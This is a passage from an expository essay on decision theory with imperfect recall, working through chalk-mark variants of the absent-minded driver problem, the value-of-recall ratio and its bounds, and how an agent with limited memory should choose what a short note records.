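The man has perfect recall. On Monday he remembers his plan and the reasons for it, and he may also have written them down, but the run is still worth −2 to him. The theorems about memory don't apply to him because they assume that the payoffs at the tips of the tree stay the same. The agent with the card does have fixed payoffs, and remembering one bit is enough to resolve its conflict. To find out whether an agent's conflict comes from forgetting or from changing payoffs, you can give it a complete record of what it has seen and done, and ask whether it still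 wants to depart from its plan. An AI agent that works in separate sessions will still want to depart from it if a later session has a different goal from the one that made the plan.

On Sunday, the man can get himself to run by promising a friend 3 if he doesn't turn up. On Monday, staying at home is then worth −3 and running −2, so he runs. Strotz proposed consistent planning, which means the man should consider only the plans he will actually carry out and choose the best of them. Under this rule, he should not plan to run unless he has made the promise.

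We can treat each agent as a team of selves. The selves of the agent with the card would cooperate if the earlier one could tell the later one what it saw. The man's Sunday and Monday selves disagree even though they know all the same things.

Siniscalchi (2010), in *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity*, studies people who change their plans for another reason, their violation of Savage's sure-thing principle. This principle says that if you would prefer one option to another whether or not some event happens, you should also prefer it before you find out. People who dislike unknown probabilities can violate it, and may then drop a plan when they learn something, even though they have forgotten nothing and have no bias towards the present. Siniscalchi applies consistent planning to them as well.

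## The driver with a note

The driver fails Kline's test because he has no record of the intersections he has passed, and Piccione and Rubinstein don't allow him one. Suppose he carries chalk and draws a cross on the dashboard whenever he drives past an intersection without exiting. At the next one, he can look at the dashboard before he decides. The payoffs are still 0 for the first exit, 4 for home and 1 for the motel. The calculations below do not come from the literature, but they use its tests of when a plan and an action agree.

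### A cross that always lasts

If the driver sets out with a clean dashboard and the chalk never rubs off, he can tell the two intersections apart. He continues at the first, where he sees no cross, and exits at the second, where he sees one. He gets home every night and earns 4 instead of 4/3. Each intersection is now a separate information set, so he has perfect recall, and his plan still looks best to him wherever he is.

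Readers of a 2010 blog post by the economist Steve Landsburg, also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, thought of similar devices. In one, the driver takes a coin on every trip and reaches for it at each intersection. If he finds it, he throws it out of the window and drives on, and if he doesn't, he turns off. Another reader pointed out that a coin on the seat is enough, provided he always sets out with the same side up.

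The driver has to remember his habit of drawing a cross at the first intersection. He can conclude from a bare dashboard that he is at the first intersection only if he is sure that he would have drawn a cross there. Suppose he knows what a cross means, but when he sees none he falls back on his old plan and continues with probability 2/3. He then turns off at the first exit one night in three and averages 8/3, so he gets only half of what the chalk could add.

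Knowing his position can help a driver more than knowing the payoffs. In *The Absent-Minded Driver Problem Redux*, Kak (2017) considers a driver who can count exits and knows how many there are, but doesn't know what any destination is worth. Kak has him give every destination the same probability. On this highway he would exit with probability 1/3 at the first intersection and 1/2 at the second, and average (0 + 4 + 1)/3 = 5/3. The driver who knows every payoff but can't count exits averages 4/3.

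### A cross that may rub off

Let r be the probability that the cross is still there when the driver reaches the second intersection. The dashboard is always clean when he sets out, so if he sees a cross, he still knows he should exit. If he sees none, he may be at the first intersection, or at the second with the cross rubbed off. Let p be the probability that he continues when he sees no cross.

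He gets past the first intersection with probability p. At the second, he finds the cross with probability r and gets 4. Otherwise he has to decide as he did before, which is worth 4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p. His expected payoff is

p[4r + (1 − r)(4 − 3p)] = 4p − 3(1 − r)p².

When r = 0, this is the payoff of the driver without chalk. In the polynomial Tewolde and colleagues would write for this problem, the chalk reduces only the squared term, which comes from trips where he sees a bare dashboard twice.

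The slope is 4 − 6(1 − r)p, which is zero at p = 2/(3(1 − r)). For r below 1/3 this is less than 1, so the driver still chooses at random when he sees no cross, though he continues more often than he did without chalk. His average payoff is 4/(3(1 − r)). If the cross survives one time in five, he continues with probability 5/6 and averages 5/3, the same average payoff as Kak's driver who counts exits but doesn't know the payoffs.

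The driver's best probability of continuing when he sees no cross reaches 1 at r = 1/3 and stays there for larger r. He then never takes the first exit. He gets home if the cross survives and ends up at the motel if it doesn't, so his expected payoff is 4r + (1 − r) = 1 + 3r.

| Chance r that the cross survives | Best chance of continuing with no cross | Average payoff | Switch that looks best on the road |
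|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2/3 | 4/3 | to 1/3 |
| 1/5 | 5/6 | 5/3 | to 5/12 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 2 | to 1/2 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 5/2 | to 5/6 |
| 5/9 | 1 | 8/3 | none |
| 3/4 | 1 | 13/4 | none |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | none |

### Where the conflict ends

The last column of the table comes from the test of time consistency, which lets the driver revise his later choices too. Suppose he sees a bare dashboard. Under his plan this happens at the first intersection on every trip, and at the second on a fraction s = (1 − r)p of trips. He therefore gives the two intersections weights of 1 and s. A new chance of continuing, q, is worth 4q − 3(1 − r)q² to him if he is at the first and 4 − 3q if he is at the second. The weighted total is

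4q − 3(1 − r)q² + s(4 − 3q),

and its slope at q = p is 4 − 9s. He is content with a plan that includes some randomising only if s = 4/9.

The driver without chalk had the same target of 4/9, since in his case s was p. The plan made in the bar also carries over, because the payoff 4p − 3(1 − r)p² equals (4s − 3s²)/(1 − r). This is the original curve scaled up by 1/(1 − r), so it still peaks at s = 2/3. In the bar, the driver would therefore like to reach the second intersection with a bare dashboard on 2/3 of trips, but on the road he would like to do so on 4/9 of them.

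With good chalk he can't reach either figure, because s is at most 1 − r even if he always continues. When r is above 1/3, s is always below 2/3, so in the bar he plans to continue for certain. When r is at least 5/9, s is at most 4/9, so on the road he also wants to continue for certain. Continuing for certain is then his only time-consistent plan.

So an unreliable note can remove the conflict completely. When r = 5/9, the driver loses the cross on four trips out of nine and ends up at the motel. When he sees a bare dashboard, he is only 9/13, or 69 percent, sure that he is at the first intersection, but he no longer wants to change his plan.

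When r is between 1/3 and 5/9, he plans in the bar to continue whenever he sees no cross, but on the road he wants to exit with some probability. If r = 1/2 and he sees no cross, he gives probability 2/3 to being at the first intersection. Continuing for certain then has an expected payoff of (2/3)(5/2) + (1/3)(1) = 2, while continuing with probability 5/6 whenever he sees no cross appears to be worth 2.03. The apparent gain is small, but if he makes this switch on every trip, his average payoff drops from 2.50 to 2.29.

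Unreliable chalk can make the time-consistent policy lose more, relative to the best plan, than it does with no chalk. A driver with no chalk who follows that policy loses 4/27, or about 0.15, per trip. With chalk of reliability r = 1/3, he loses 2/9, or about 0.22. The loss then falls as r increases, reaching zero at r = 5/9.

If the driver can revise only his present act, there is no conflict at any r, since planning-optimal policies are action-optimal. The chalk strengthens this result when r is above 1/3. With the other visit held fixed at the planned p, the gain from continuing rather than exiting at a bare dashboard is proportional to 4 − 6s. Up to r = 1/3 the gain is zero, so the driver is indifferent, as he was without chalk. Above 1/3 it is positive, so he has a reason to continue that doesn't depend on having planned to.

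A driver who can't toss a coin gains even more from unreliable chalk. He still plans to continue whenever he sees no cross. When he sees none, exiting is worth 4(1 − r)/(2 − r) to him and continuing is worth (2 + 2r)/(2 − r). The two are equal at r = 1/3, so he has no wish to exit if the cross survives at least one time in three.

These thresholds depend partly on how the driver forms his beliefs. A halfer is more confident than a thirder that he is at the first intersection, so when he finds no note, he is willing to continue for certain once r reaches 1/2, whereas a thirder needs r to reach 5/9.

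Whether the note removes the conflict between the driver's plan and his later preference depends on the payoffs as well as on r, the chance that the cross survives. The driver lacks a-loss recall for any r below 1, so by Kline's theorem some payoffs bring the conflict back unless the cross always survives. Suppose r is 0.9 and the highway ends at a washed-out bridge worth −12 instead of a motel. In the bar, his best plan is to always continue when he sees no cross, which earns him 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 12 = 2.4 on average. On the road, when he sees no cross, he would prefer to continue with probability only 3/4.

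### Last night's cross

Now suppose that crosses never rub off, but with probability f the driver forgets to wipe the dashboard and sets out with last night's cross still on it. If he sees no cross, he must be at the first intersection and should continue. If he sees one, he may be at the second intersection, or at the first with an old cross. Let x be the probability that he continues when he sees a cross.

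On a clean start, he passes the first intersection and sees a cross only at the second, where his choice is worth 4 − 3x. On a stale start, he sees a cross at both intersections, so the chalk is no help and he is back in the original problem, worth 4x − 3x². On average he gets

f(4x − 3x²) + (1 − f)(4 − 3x).

The driver without chalk used the same formula on the road, with his belief α that he was at the first intersection in place of f. But α depended on his own plan, whereas f depends only on how often the driver with chalk forgets to wipe the dashboard, so he can hold f fixed when choosing his plan. The answer has the same form as before, so he should continue with probability (7f − 3)/(6f), or never if that is negative.

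It is negative as long as f is below 3/7. Up to that point he should obey the cross and exit, which earns him 4(1 − f). At f = 3/7, exiting and continuing are worth the same. Exiting carries a 43 percent chance of turning into the disastrous area and is worth 4 × 4/7 = 16/7. Continuing is worth 4 if the cross is stale, because he will exit at the next intersection, and 1 if it is fresh, because he misses his turning and sleeps at the motel, so it also averages 16/7.

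When f, the chance that the cross is stale, is above 3/7, he should sometimes ignore the cross. If it is stale on three nights out of four, his best plan is to continue half the time when he sees one, which averages 25/16, or about 1.56. Obeying it every time would average only 1, less than the 4/3 he could earn without any chalk. Always obeying is worse than having no chalk whenever f is above 2/3. Chalk can't lower the value of his best plan, though, because an agent with no opponents can always ignore what it has recorded, as Berker and colleagues observe.

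The conflict between plan and action appears at the same threshold. Up to f = 3/7, the driver exits at the first cross he sees, so he never sees two on one trip. When he sees a cross, his belief that he is at the first intersection is therefore f, and his calculation on the road matches the one he made in the bar. Above 3/7, he may see two crosses on one trip. He counts those trips twice, so at a cross he wants to halve his planned chance of continuing. For f = 3/4, he would switch from 1/2 to 1/4. At f = 1, there is always a cross on the dashboard, and he wants to switch from 2/3 to 1/3, as he did without chalk.

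Both faults can occur together. If the driver follows the simple rule of exiting when he sees a cross and continuing when he doesn't, he earns

(1 − f)(1 + 3r),

where f is the chance of seeing a cross at the first intersection and r the chance of seeing one at the second. Starting from perfect chalk, losing the cross one time in ten lowers his average from 4 to 3.7, and finding a stale one at the start one time in ten lowers it to 3.6. A lost cross costs him 3, because he gets the motel instead of home. A stale one costs him 4, because he gets nothing. If the motel were worth less than the disastrous area, lost crosses would be the more expensive fault.

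### A cross that only replaces the coin

Suppose the dashboard is so dirty that the driver is equally likely to see a cross at either intersection, and seeing one at the first doesn't affect his chance of seeing one at the second. Then r = f, and the cross is no evidence about where he is. A driver who can randomize by tossing a coin can't gain from it. Whatever he does on seeing a cross or a bare dashboard, his overall chance p of continuing is the same at both intersections, so his expected payoff is again 4p − 3p².

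A driver without a coin can use the dashboard to randomize. If he makes out a cross on it a third of the time and exits whenever he does, he continues with probability 2/3 and raises his average payoff from 1 to 4/3. Traffic lights at the two intersections would work just as well if each were red a third of the time and they changed independently.

The driver can do better if what he sees at one intersection is linked to what he sees at the other, even when he can't tell which comes first. One reader of Landsburg's post described a way to do this, apparently crediting it to Aumann and colleagues. The driver drops a coin on the passenger seat without looking at it. At an intersection, he exits if the coin shows tails. If it shows heads, he turns it over and continues. Half the time the coin starts on heads and he gets home, and otherwise he exits too early. In Landsburg's version, where home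 is worth 1 and everywhere else 0, the trick doubles his chance of getting home from 1/4 to 1/2.

With the payoffs used here, the trick earns 2 on average. It works like chalk with f = 1/2, with tails in place of the cross. Because 1/2 is above 3/7, the driver can do slightly better by driving on one time in six when he sees tails, leaving the coin as it is. He then averages 49/24, or about 2.04. If he looks at the coin before he sets out and makes sure it shows heads, the trick earns 4.

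Kak discusses a version that Cabello and Calsamiglia proposed in 2005, in which the driver has quantum bits that each come out as 0 or 1 when he measures them. If the bits at the two intersections are independent, they help him no more than tossing a coin at each. If they are entangled so that their results always differ, he exits at one intersection, chosen at random, and would continue at the other, so he averages 2. Kak objects that it is unfair to compare this driver with one who has no aids, because a car that kept count of the exits would do as well. The objection seems right, and even a counter is unnecessary. A friend could toss a coin to decide which intersection gets a sign reading "exit" and which gets one reading "continue", and the driver would also average 2.

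### What the chalk is worth

Piccione and Rubinstein left out the cost of memory, but we can include it by letting the driver buy chalk for one trip before he leaves the bar. The most he should pay is his payoff with the chalk minus the 4/3 he gets without it. If the mark lasts with probability r, this is 4r/(3(1 − r)) for r up to 1/3 and 3r − 1/3 above that. Chalk that never fails is worth 8/3, and chalk that lasts half the time is worth 7/6.

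Improving bad chalk is worth less than improving good chalk. Raising r from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.15 to the driver's payoff, while any rise of 0.1 above r = 1/3 adds 0.3. So if a shop charges in proportion to r, he should buy either perfect chalk or none. At a price of 2r, he nets 2 with perfect chalk, 1.5 with chalk that lasts half the time and 1.33 with none. At 3r, he should buy none.

The same holds at first if he draws several crosses. Suppose each one survives one time in ten, independently of the others. The first adds 0.15 to his average payoff, and each later one adds more than the one before, up to the fourth, which adds 0.20. From the fifth on, each adds less. A driver who finds one faint cross hardly worth the trouble may therefore be wrong to conclude that a second would be even less worthwhile.

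Whether he pays for the chalk or for each cross also matters. When crosses never fail, he draws exactly one per trip, so drawing is worthwhile as long as it costs less than 8/3. When they can rub off, he sometimes draws a useless second one as he drives past his exit. A driver who always continues at a bare dashboard draws 2 − r crosses per trip on average. With r = 1/2, he does better than the driver without chalk only if each cross costs less than 7/9.

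Once the driver relies on the crosses, he can't gain by leaving one out. If the chalk is reliable and he drives past the first intersection without drawing a cross, he finds a bare dashboard at the second, takes it for the first, draws his cross there and carries on to the motel. Each cross lowers his payoff by c, and he still draws one, so he gets 1 − c instead of 4 − c and loses 3.

That reliance can also keep him drawing crosses when he would do better without chalk. If c is between 8/3 and 4, he would get a higher payoff by not using chalk and continuing with probability 2/3 at every intersection. Drawing the cross is still action-optimal, because leaving it out is even worse when his later behaviour is fixed. The woman who parks on the less convenient level because she expects to look there is in the same position. Here it would help him to be able to revise his whole policy on the road.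 With reliable chalk, he knows from the bare dashboard that he is at the first intersection, so he would make the same calculation as in the bar and stop using the chalk.

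## How much remembering can be worth

Perfect chalk triples the driver's average payoff, from 4/3 to 4. Berker and colleagues call this ratio the value of recall, which is the best payoff an agent can get with perfect recall divided by the best it can get without it.

The ratio doesn't depend on whether payoffs are in dollars or cents, but it does depend on where zero is set. If every destination were worth 1 more, the driver would get 5 with chalk and 7/3 without, and the ratio would fall to 15/7, although the chalk would still add 8/3. Berker and colleagues assume that payoffs are never negative. Their ratio is easiest to interpret when 0 means the agent has achieved nothing.

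### Restoring memory and nothing else

To compute the ratio, we need to decide what an agent with perfect recall would know. Berker and colleagues split each information set so that two points stay together only if the agent had the same experience on the way to both. This gives the agent perfect recall with as little splitting as possible, because any other split that does so also separates these points.

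Comparing the forgetful agent with one that knows everything would overstate the value of memory, though it would be simpler. In one of their examples, retold here as another drive, a fair coin that the driver never sees puts him on one of two roads. The long road has two intersections, and he gets 3 if he continues at the first and exits at the second. The short road has one intersection, and he gets 1 if he exits there. Any other outcome is worth 0, and all three intersections look alike.

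- Without memory, his best policy is to continue with probability 1/3, which averages 2/3.
- With perfect recall, he knows whether he has already passed an intersection. He continues at the first one he comes to and exits if he reaches another, which averages 3/2.
- With full information, he also knows which road he is on, so he exits at once on the short road. He then averages 2.

The increase from 3/2 to 2 comes from learning how the coin fell, which he never knew and so can't have forgotten. The value of recall is therefore (3/2)/(2/3) = 9/4. Using the full-information value of 2 instead of 3/2 would overstate it as 3.

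Whether an agent has forgotten something or never knew it depends on how one draws the tree. Suppose each road starts with a sign that names it, and the driver has to press a button to show that he has read the sign. The button gives him no real choice, but it adds a decision point to his experience. If he then forgets the sign, his best payoff is still 2/3, but an agent with perfect recall would now know the road, so the value of recall becomes 3. Berker and colleagues show that one can turn any missing information into forgotten information in this way, so the value of recall is only as meaningful as the modeller's account of what the agent once knew.

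### When memory adds nothing

If a single agent faces no chance moves and is not absent-minded, the value of recall is exactly 1. The agent makes every choice on the path to the outcome with the highest payoff, and the path passes through each information set at most once. A policy can therefore prescribe the action the path requires at each of these sets. This policy reaches the best outcome for certain, so better memory cannot improve on it.

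The garage without the sign is a problem of this kind. Such problems also always have a-loss recall, since any two paths can separate only at one of the agent's choices.

Memory can therefore raise the best payoff only if the agent is absent-minded or the problem involves chance. Berker and colleagues bound the effect of each separately.

### Losing one's place

An absent-minded agent may need to act differently on different visits to the same information set, and the most it can do is randomise in the right proportions. Berker and colleagues measure how hard this makes an outcome to reach. Suppose that, at each information set the path to the outcome passes more than once, the agent takes each action with probability equal to the share of visits on which the path uses it. The absent-mindedness coefficient is the probability that the agent makes all the right choices on those visits.

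To get home, the driver has to continue at one of the two intersections and exit at the other. Each action has a share of 1/2, so the coefficient is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The motel has a coefficient of 1 because he takes the same action both times. In a problem without chance moves, no policy can reach an outcome with a probability above its coefficient. This is because, if a path uses an action on k visits out of n and the driver takes that action with probability p, then p^k(1 − p)^(n−k) is highest when p equals the action's share, k/n.

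This gives an upper bound on the value of recall. With perfect recall and no chance moves, the agent gets the highest payoff in the tree. Without perfect recall, the agent can at least aim at a single outcome and earn that outcome's payoff multiplied by its coefficient. For the driver, aiming at home gives 4 × 1/4 = 1, and aiming at the motel also gives 1. The bound is therefore 4/1 = 4, while the true value is 3.

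The bound is too high here because it counts the payoff from only one destination at a time. A driver who continues with probability 1/2 gets an average of 1 from reaching home and another 1/4 from ending up at the motel. How far off the bound is depends on the motel's payoff, as these calculations show for his road.

| Worth of the motel | Best average payoff without memory | Value of recall | Upper bound |
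|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 4/3 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 4/3 | 4/3 |

On this road, memory is worth at most a factor of 4, whatever the payoffs. More generally, Berker and colleagues show that for any tree without chance moves, the largest value of recall over all payoffs is 1 divided by the smallest coefficient.

The bound assumes that the agent can randomise. If the motel is worth 0, a driver who cannot randomise gets 0 whatever he does, so chalk improves his payoff by an infinite factor.

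With more visits, the factor can become very large. In one of their examples, an agent chooses L or R in each of n rounds, and its memory is reset after each one. It gets 1 if it plays L in the first half and R in the second, and the game ends with 0 at its first mistake. An agent with perfect recall always gets 1. The forgetful agent knows the rule but never knows which round it is in, so it can do no better than toss a fair coin each time, which succeeds with probability 2^(−n). For n = 2, this is the driver whose motel is worth 0. For ten rounds the value of recall is 1,024, and for twenty it is more than a million.

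With two actions, forgetting does the most harm when the agent has to play each equally often. If the agent had to play L nine times and then R once, it would choose L with probability 0.9 and succeed about 3.9 percent of the time, so memory would make success about 26 times as likely. Forgetting does more harm when there are more actions. Suppose someone has to enter a ten-digit code that uses every digit once, and forgets after each keystroke how many digits he has entered. He knows the code, but his chance of entering it correctly is one in ten billion, the same as if he were guessing.

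### Forgetting what chance did

The second source of loss affects agents that always know how far along they are. In another of Berker and colleagues' examples, chance picks one of n options with equal probability. The agent sees the option and copies it, then has to copy it again from memory. It gets 1 if both copies are right and 0 otherwise. With perfect recall it always gets 1. If it forgets the option after the first copy, its second answer can't depend on which option chance picked, so that answer is right with probability 1/n, and the value of recall is n.

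Repetition doesn't increase the loss here, though it does for the agent that has lost its place. An agent that had to copy the option five more times could still succeed with probability 1/n by choosing one option in advance and naming it every time.

Without absent-mindedness, the value of recall is at most the number of outcomes that chance can produce once the agent has fixed a policy. For a single chance move, this is the number of branches. If more chance moves can follow, it is the sum of the counts for the branches. Where the agent's choices determine which chance move comes next, it is the largest of the counts for those choices.

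To prove this, suppose an agent with perfect recall follows its best policy, which leads to one of ℓ outcomes, depending on chance. Its expected payoff is a sum of ℓ terms, each an outcome's probability times its payoff. The largest term is at least 1/ℓ of the sum. A forgetful agent can pick the outcome with the largest term and always take the actions that lead to it, so its expected payoff is at least that term.

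In the garage with the sign, ℓ is 2, since the sign points either up or down. The woman gets 10 if she remembers the sign and 8 if she forgets it, so the value of recall is 5/4. Forgetting hurts her less than the bound allows because she still gets 6 from the meter on days when the sign points down. If the meter were worth nothing, she would get 5 without memory and the value of recall would be 2.

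Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *What You Earn from What You Learn*, replace this bound with the exact maximum value of recall that any choice of payoffs can produce in a given tree. They look at the outcomes that a policy with perfect recall can lead to, and join two of them by a line if they require different actions at the same information set, so that no forgetful policy could lead to both.

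Suppose five clients are arranged in a ring, and each pair of neighbours shares a contract about which they want opposite answers. A clerk meets one client, chosen at random, who asks about both of his contracts. The clerk gets 1 if both answers suit the client and 0 otherwise. At each question, the clerk has forgotten who the client is and what else the client has asked. A clerk with perfect recall always gets 1. The forgetful clerk has to settle on one answer per contract, so he can never satisfy two neighbours. He can therefore satisfy at most two of the five clients, and at best he gets 2/5 on average.

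The value of recall is therefore 5/2, while the count of chance outcomes gives a bound of 5. In general, the value of recall is the fractional chromatic number of the diagram of conflicts, for the perfect-recall policy that makes this number largest. The fractional chromatic number is the largest total weight the outcomes can have if no conflict-free set of them weighs more than 1. In the clerk's ring, each of the five outcomes can have a weight of 1/2, for a total of 5/2.

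### Both kinds of loss together

If an agent is absent-minded and also faces chance moves, the two bounds multiply, so the value of recall is at most the largest number of chance outcomes divided by the smallest absent-mindedness coefficient. The argument is the same as before, except that a forgetful agent aiming at one outcome now also has to make the right choices by luck.

For the driver on one of two unknown roads, the count is 2 and the smallest coefficient is 1/4, so the bound is 8, while the true value is 9/4. Taking his payoffs into account lowers the bound to 3, because he averages 3/2 with perfect recall and is sure of 1/2 if he aims only at the short road's exit.

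Bounds are useful because the value of recall, the ratio of the best payoff with perfect recall to the best payoff of a forgetful agent, is hard to compute exactly. The numerator can be computed quickly, but computing the denominator is NP-hard. Dividing the numerator by the ratio gives the denominator, so computing the ratio is also NP-hard, even with one agent.

Finding the largest value of recall that any payoffs could produce is easy without chance moves, because it only requires computing the coefficients. With chance moves it seems to be harder than any NP-complete problem, even without absent-mindedness. The 2026 paper proves that deciding whether this value reaches a given threshold is complete for a class one level above NP. To show that it does, one has to find a good policy for an agent with perfect recall and show that no forgetful policy achieves much of the same payoff. Even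 estimating the value to within a factor slightly below the square root of the number of outcomes is NP-hard.

Theorists know limits on the ratio for some whole families of problems. For example, several guards who protect the same buildings but can't coordinate their patrols are like one forgetful defender. An attacker learns how often they guard each building and uses this to pick his target. Berker and colleagues restate a 2013 result by Albert Jiang and others on such security games in terms of the value of recall. If all the targets are alike, the largest value of recall lies between 4/3 and about 1.58, so letting the guards coordinate can raise their payoff by at most about 58 percent.

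The single-agent bounds all compare the best policy with memory to the best policy without it. A forgetful agent that has only found an evidential equilibrium may earn much less than its best policy would, so memory could be worth more to it than the bounds allow. Berker and colleagues identify problems in which this shortfall is limited. For example, an agent might choose an area to cover at each of several decision points, where its payoff is the total area covered, with overlaps counted once. Any evidential equilibrium then earns at least half of what the best policy does, so the bound on the value of recall at most doubles.

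### Why memory can't lower the best payoff

For a single agent that chooses its best policy, the value of recall is never below 1. Perfect recall splits information sets into smaller ones. The agent can still get its old payoff by doing at every part of a set what it would have done at the original set, and it may also have gained some better policies.

For the same reason, a free and accurate note never lowers the best payoff. A note that records only what the agent has seen and done can't help more than perfect recall would, so the value of recall limits its benefit, and no mark on the dashboard can more than triple the driver's 4/3. A note from someone who knows more than the agent ever did can exceed this limit. If a friend told the driver which of the two roads he was on, and he also kept track of the intersections he had passed, he would average 2 instead of 3/2.

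*The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) proves a similar result for an AI agent that can look up stored information before it acts. After the lookup, the agent can still do whatever it would have done without it, so the best use of the information can't be worse than not having it. The guarantee holds only for the best use, so a lookup can help or hurt under the policies that agents actually follow. It also doesn't account for the resources the lookup uses, which can outweigh what the agent gains.

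The result assumes a single agent, because other players may react to what an agent can remember. It also assumes that the forgetful agent has found its best policy. Perfect recall makes a best policy easier to find, so it can help an agent even when the value of recall is 1.

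## What a short note should say

The chalk cross on the driver's dashboard holds one bit, which is enough because he only has to tell two intersections apart. Other agents have more worth remembering than they can write down, so they have to choose what to record. One choice is whether to record what they saw or what to do about it.

### Facts and orders

Orders suit short notes because an order only has to distinguish between the acts open to the reader, however many situations the writer might have been in. The officer Piccione and Rubinstein used to answer Battigalli can't describe the enemy's position to the artillery, but he can signal "open fire". Similarly, suppose an agent draws a card from a pack of 52 and later has to name its colour. Identifying the card takes six bits, while "name red" or "name black" takes one, and either kind of note lets the agent answer correctly every time.

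This saving depends on the reader learning nothing new that affects the choice. Suppose a referee will ask for either the colour or the suit, with equal probability, and the agent doesn't know which when it writes the note. A right answer is worth 1. With the note "name red", the agent is right if the referee asks for the colour, but has to guess between hearts and diamonds if he asks for the suit. The agent averages 3/4, and no other use of one bit does better. To cover both questions, the order has to be "name red if he asks for the colour, and hearts if he asks for the suit". There are four such orders, one for each suit, so the note needs two bits, as many as it would need to record the suit.

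A fact can also be worth more than an order of the same length. Suppose the woman in the garage with the sign can leave herself one bit, and in the evening she is equally likely to come in through the north or the south lobby. The left-hand stairs go up from the north lobby and down from the south lobby. If she writes "upper level", she finds the car from either lobby and gets 10. If she writes "left-hand stairs", the note leads her to the car only when she comes in through the lobby she had in mind. If she follows that note, she gets 5 on average, less than the 8 she can get with no note.

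In general, two pasts can share a note without loss if a single plan for everything that may still happen is best after both. Hu (2022), in *Forgetful updating and stubborn decision-makers*, uses a computer science result with the same form, the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which determines how much memory a machine needs by grouping the histories it never has to tell apart.

An order has the advantage that its reader needs to know less. An agent that finds "the card was red" must still know the payoffs, whereas one that finds "name red" can just follow the instruction. Similarly, the driver would understand the word "exit" without having to remember what it stood for, as he must with a cross on the dashboard.

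A reader who knows the writer's rule can also infer the fact from the order. For example, an agent that changes its plan on seeing a red card, and remembers the new plan, can tell at the last stage that the card was red. Halpern (2018), in *A Computer Scientist Looks at Game Theory*, concludes that such an agent effectively has perfect recall because it keeps track of its plan.

An agent that may not store certain facts can't always get around the rule by storing instructions instead. Tewolde and colleagues mention a driving assistant that takes over when the human driver makes a major error. It must judge how good the driver is but may not store information about him. If it left itself the instruction "take over earlier", it would be storing its judgment of the driver in another form.

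### How far a few bits go

In Berker and colleagues' copying game, an agent has to repeat one of n equally likely options from memory. Without a note, it succeeds with probability 1/n. With a note of k bits, it succeeds with probability 2^k/n, or with certainty once 2^k reaches n. There are 2^k different notes of k bits, and the agent can name only one option for each, so it can be right about at most 2^k of the n options.

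Each bit in the note doubles the chance of success, so the last bits add the most. With 1,024 options, nine bits raise the chance to 1/2, and the tenth raises it to 1.

If the options are not equally likely, the agent should use its notes for the likeliest ones. Suppose there are four options with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Without a note, the agent names the first and is right half the time. If it can make one mark, it should leave the paper blank for the first option and mark it for the second, which raises its chance to 3/4. The blank paper works as a message as long as the agent can rely on marks not to disappear.

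A note is even more useful to an agent that has lost its place, like the one that must play L in the first half of n rounds and R in the second half. With ten rounds and no note, it wins about one time in a thousand.

Now give it one bit that it can read and change in every round. The bit starts at 0, which means "play L", and the agent plays R once the bit is 1. It has no way of counting the rounds, so after each L it changes the bit to 1 with probability 2/n. It wins if it makes the change exactly after round n/2, which has probability

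(2/n)(1 − 2/n)^(n/2 − 1).

For ten rounds this is 0.2 × 0.8⁴, or about 0.082. For twenty rounds it is about 0.039, compared with about one in a million without the bit.

The agent still has to randomise. A fixed rule would change the bit either after the first round or never, and both are wrong when n is 4 or more. Since the agent can't keep track of time, it decides when to change the bit by tossing a coin that comes up once in n/2 rounds on average. The table gives the chance of success for ten rounds with more memory. The methods for one and two bits may not be the best possible.

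| Memory | Method | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| None | Toss a fair coin each round | 0.001 |
| One bit | Switch from L to R with probability 1/5 after each L | 0.082 |
| Two bits | Use three values for L and one for R | 0.25 |
| Three bits | Count to five, then switch | 1 |

With two bits, the agent can call the values A, B, C and D, and play R only at D. It moves from A to B to C. After playing L at C, it tosses a fair coin to decide whether to go on to D or back to B. It reaches C in round 3, and again in round 5 if it goes back. It switches to R at the right moment, round 6, if it goes back after the first toss and on to D after the second, which has probability 1/4. Three bits have eight values, and counting to five takes only six, so the agent no longer needs a coin.

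### Which distinctions to keep

In the copying game all distinctions are equally good, so the agent only has to decide how many to keep. Usually it also has to decide which ones. Suppose a waiter takes an order from one of nine guests, chosen at random, and then has to pick a set menu in the kitchen. Each menu suits three of the guests. By the time he gets there he has forgotten who the guest was, and his note can take only three forms. He should write the same note for two guests if the same menu suits them. If the guests sit at three tables and there is a menu to suit each table, he only needs to write down the table.

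He can go wrong if he chooses the groups one at a time. Suppose a fourth menu suits one guest from each table. It suits three guests, as many as any other menu, so he might reasonably start with it. Each of the other menus then adds only two new guests, so with two more menus he can satisfy only seven of the nine.

Berker and colleagues prove that this kind of problem is NP-hard in general. They study how to split an agent's information sets a limited number of times so that its best payoff rises the most. Their proof uses a game like the waiter's to show that an agent that could always solve the problem could also determine whether some of a given collection of three-member sets cover every item exactly once, which is a standard hard problem. Splitting information sets optimally remains hard even if the agent can learn, without any computation, what any proposed set of distinctions would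 earn. The difficulty comes from the number of possible groupings, since there are already 3,025 ways to divide nine guests into three groups.

The question matters in practice because many algorithms for solving games take longer when there are more information sets. Designers of poker programs therefore have to decide which details of a hand are less important, and make the programs forget those.

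An agent can also learn by trial what to keep. In machine learning, agents are usually given only their most recent observations. In one standard test, the agent sees a coloured cue at the entrance of a maze, walks down a corridor, and must turn left or right at the end depending on the cue. A window of recent observations has to be as long as the walk, or the cue drops out of it. *Beyond Sliding Windows* (Nangue Tasse, Riemer and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the agent choose at each step which stored observation to discard, and trains it on the rewards it receives. In a maze that requires a window of 16 observations, this agent needs only two slots, one for the cue and one for what it sees now, and two are enough for a corridor of any length.

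The agent with two slots can't tell how far along the corridor it is, so it misjudges how soon it will get its reward. In a corridor with three grey cells, if each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by a tenth, the agent values its position at about 0.81 in every cell, although the true value in the first is about 0.73. It still turns the right way at the end, because its memory holds enough for the best decision, though not for an accurate forecast. The same is true of the artillery when it hears only "open fire".

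### A small memory and a long stream of evidence

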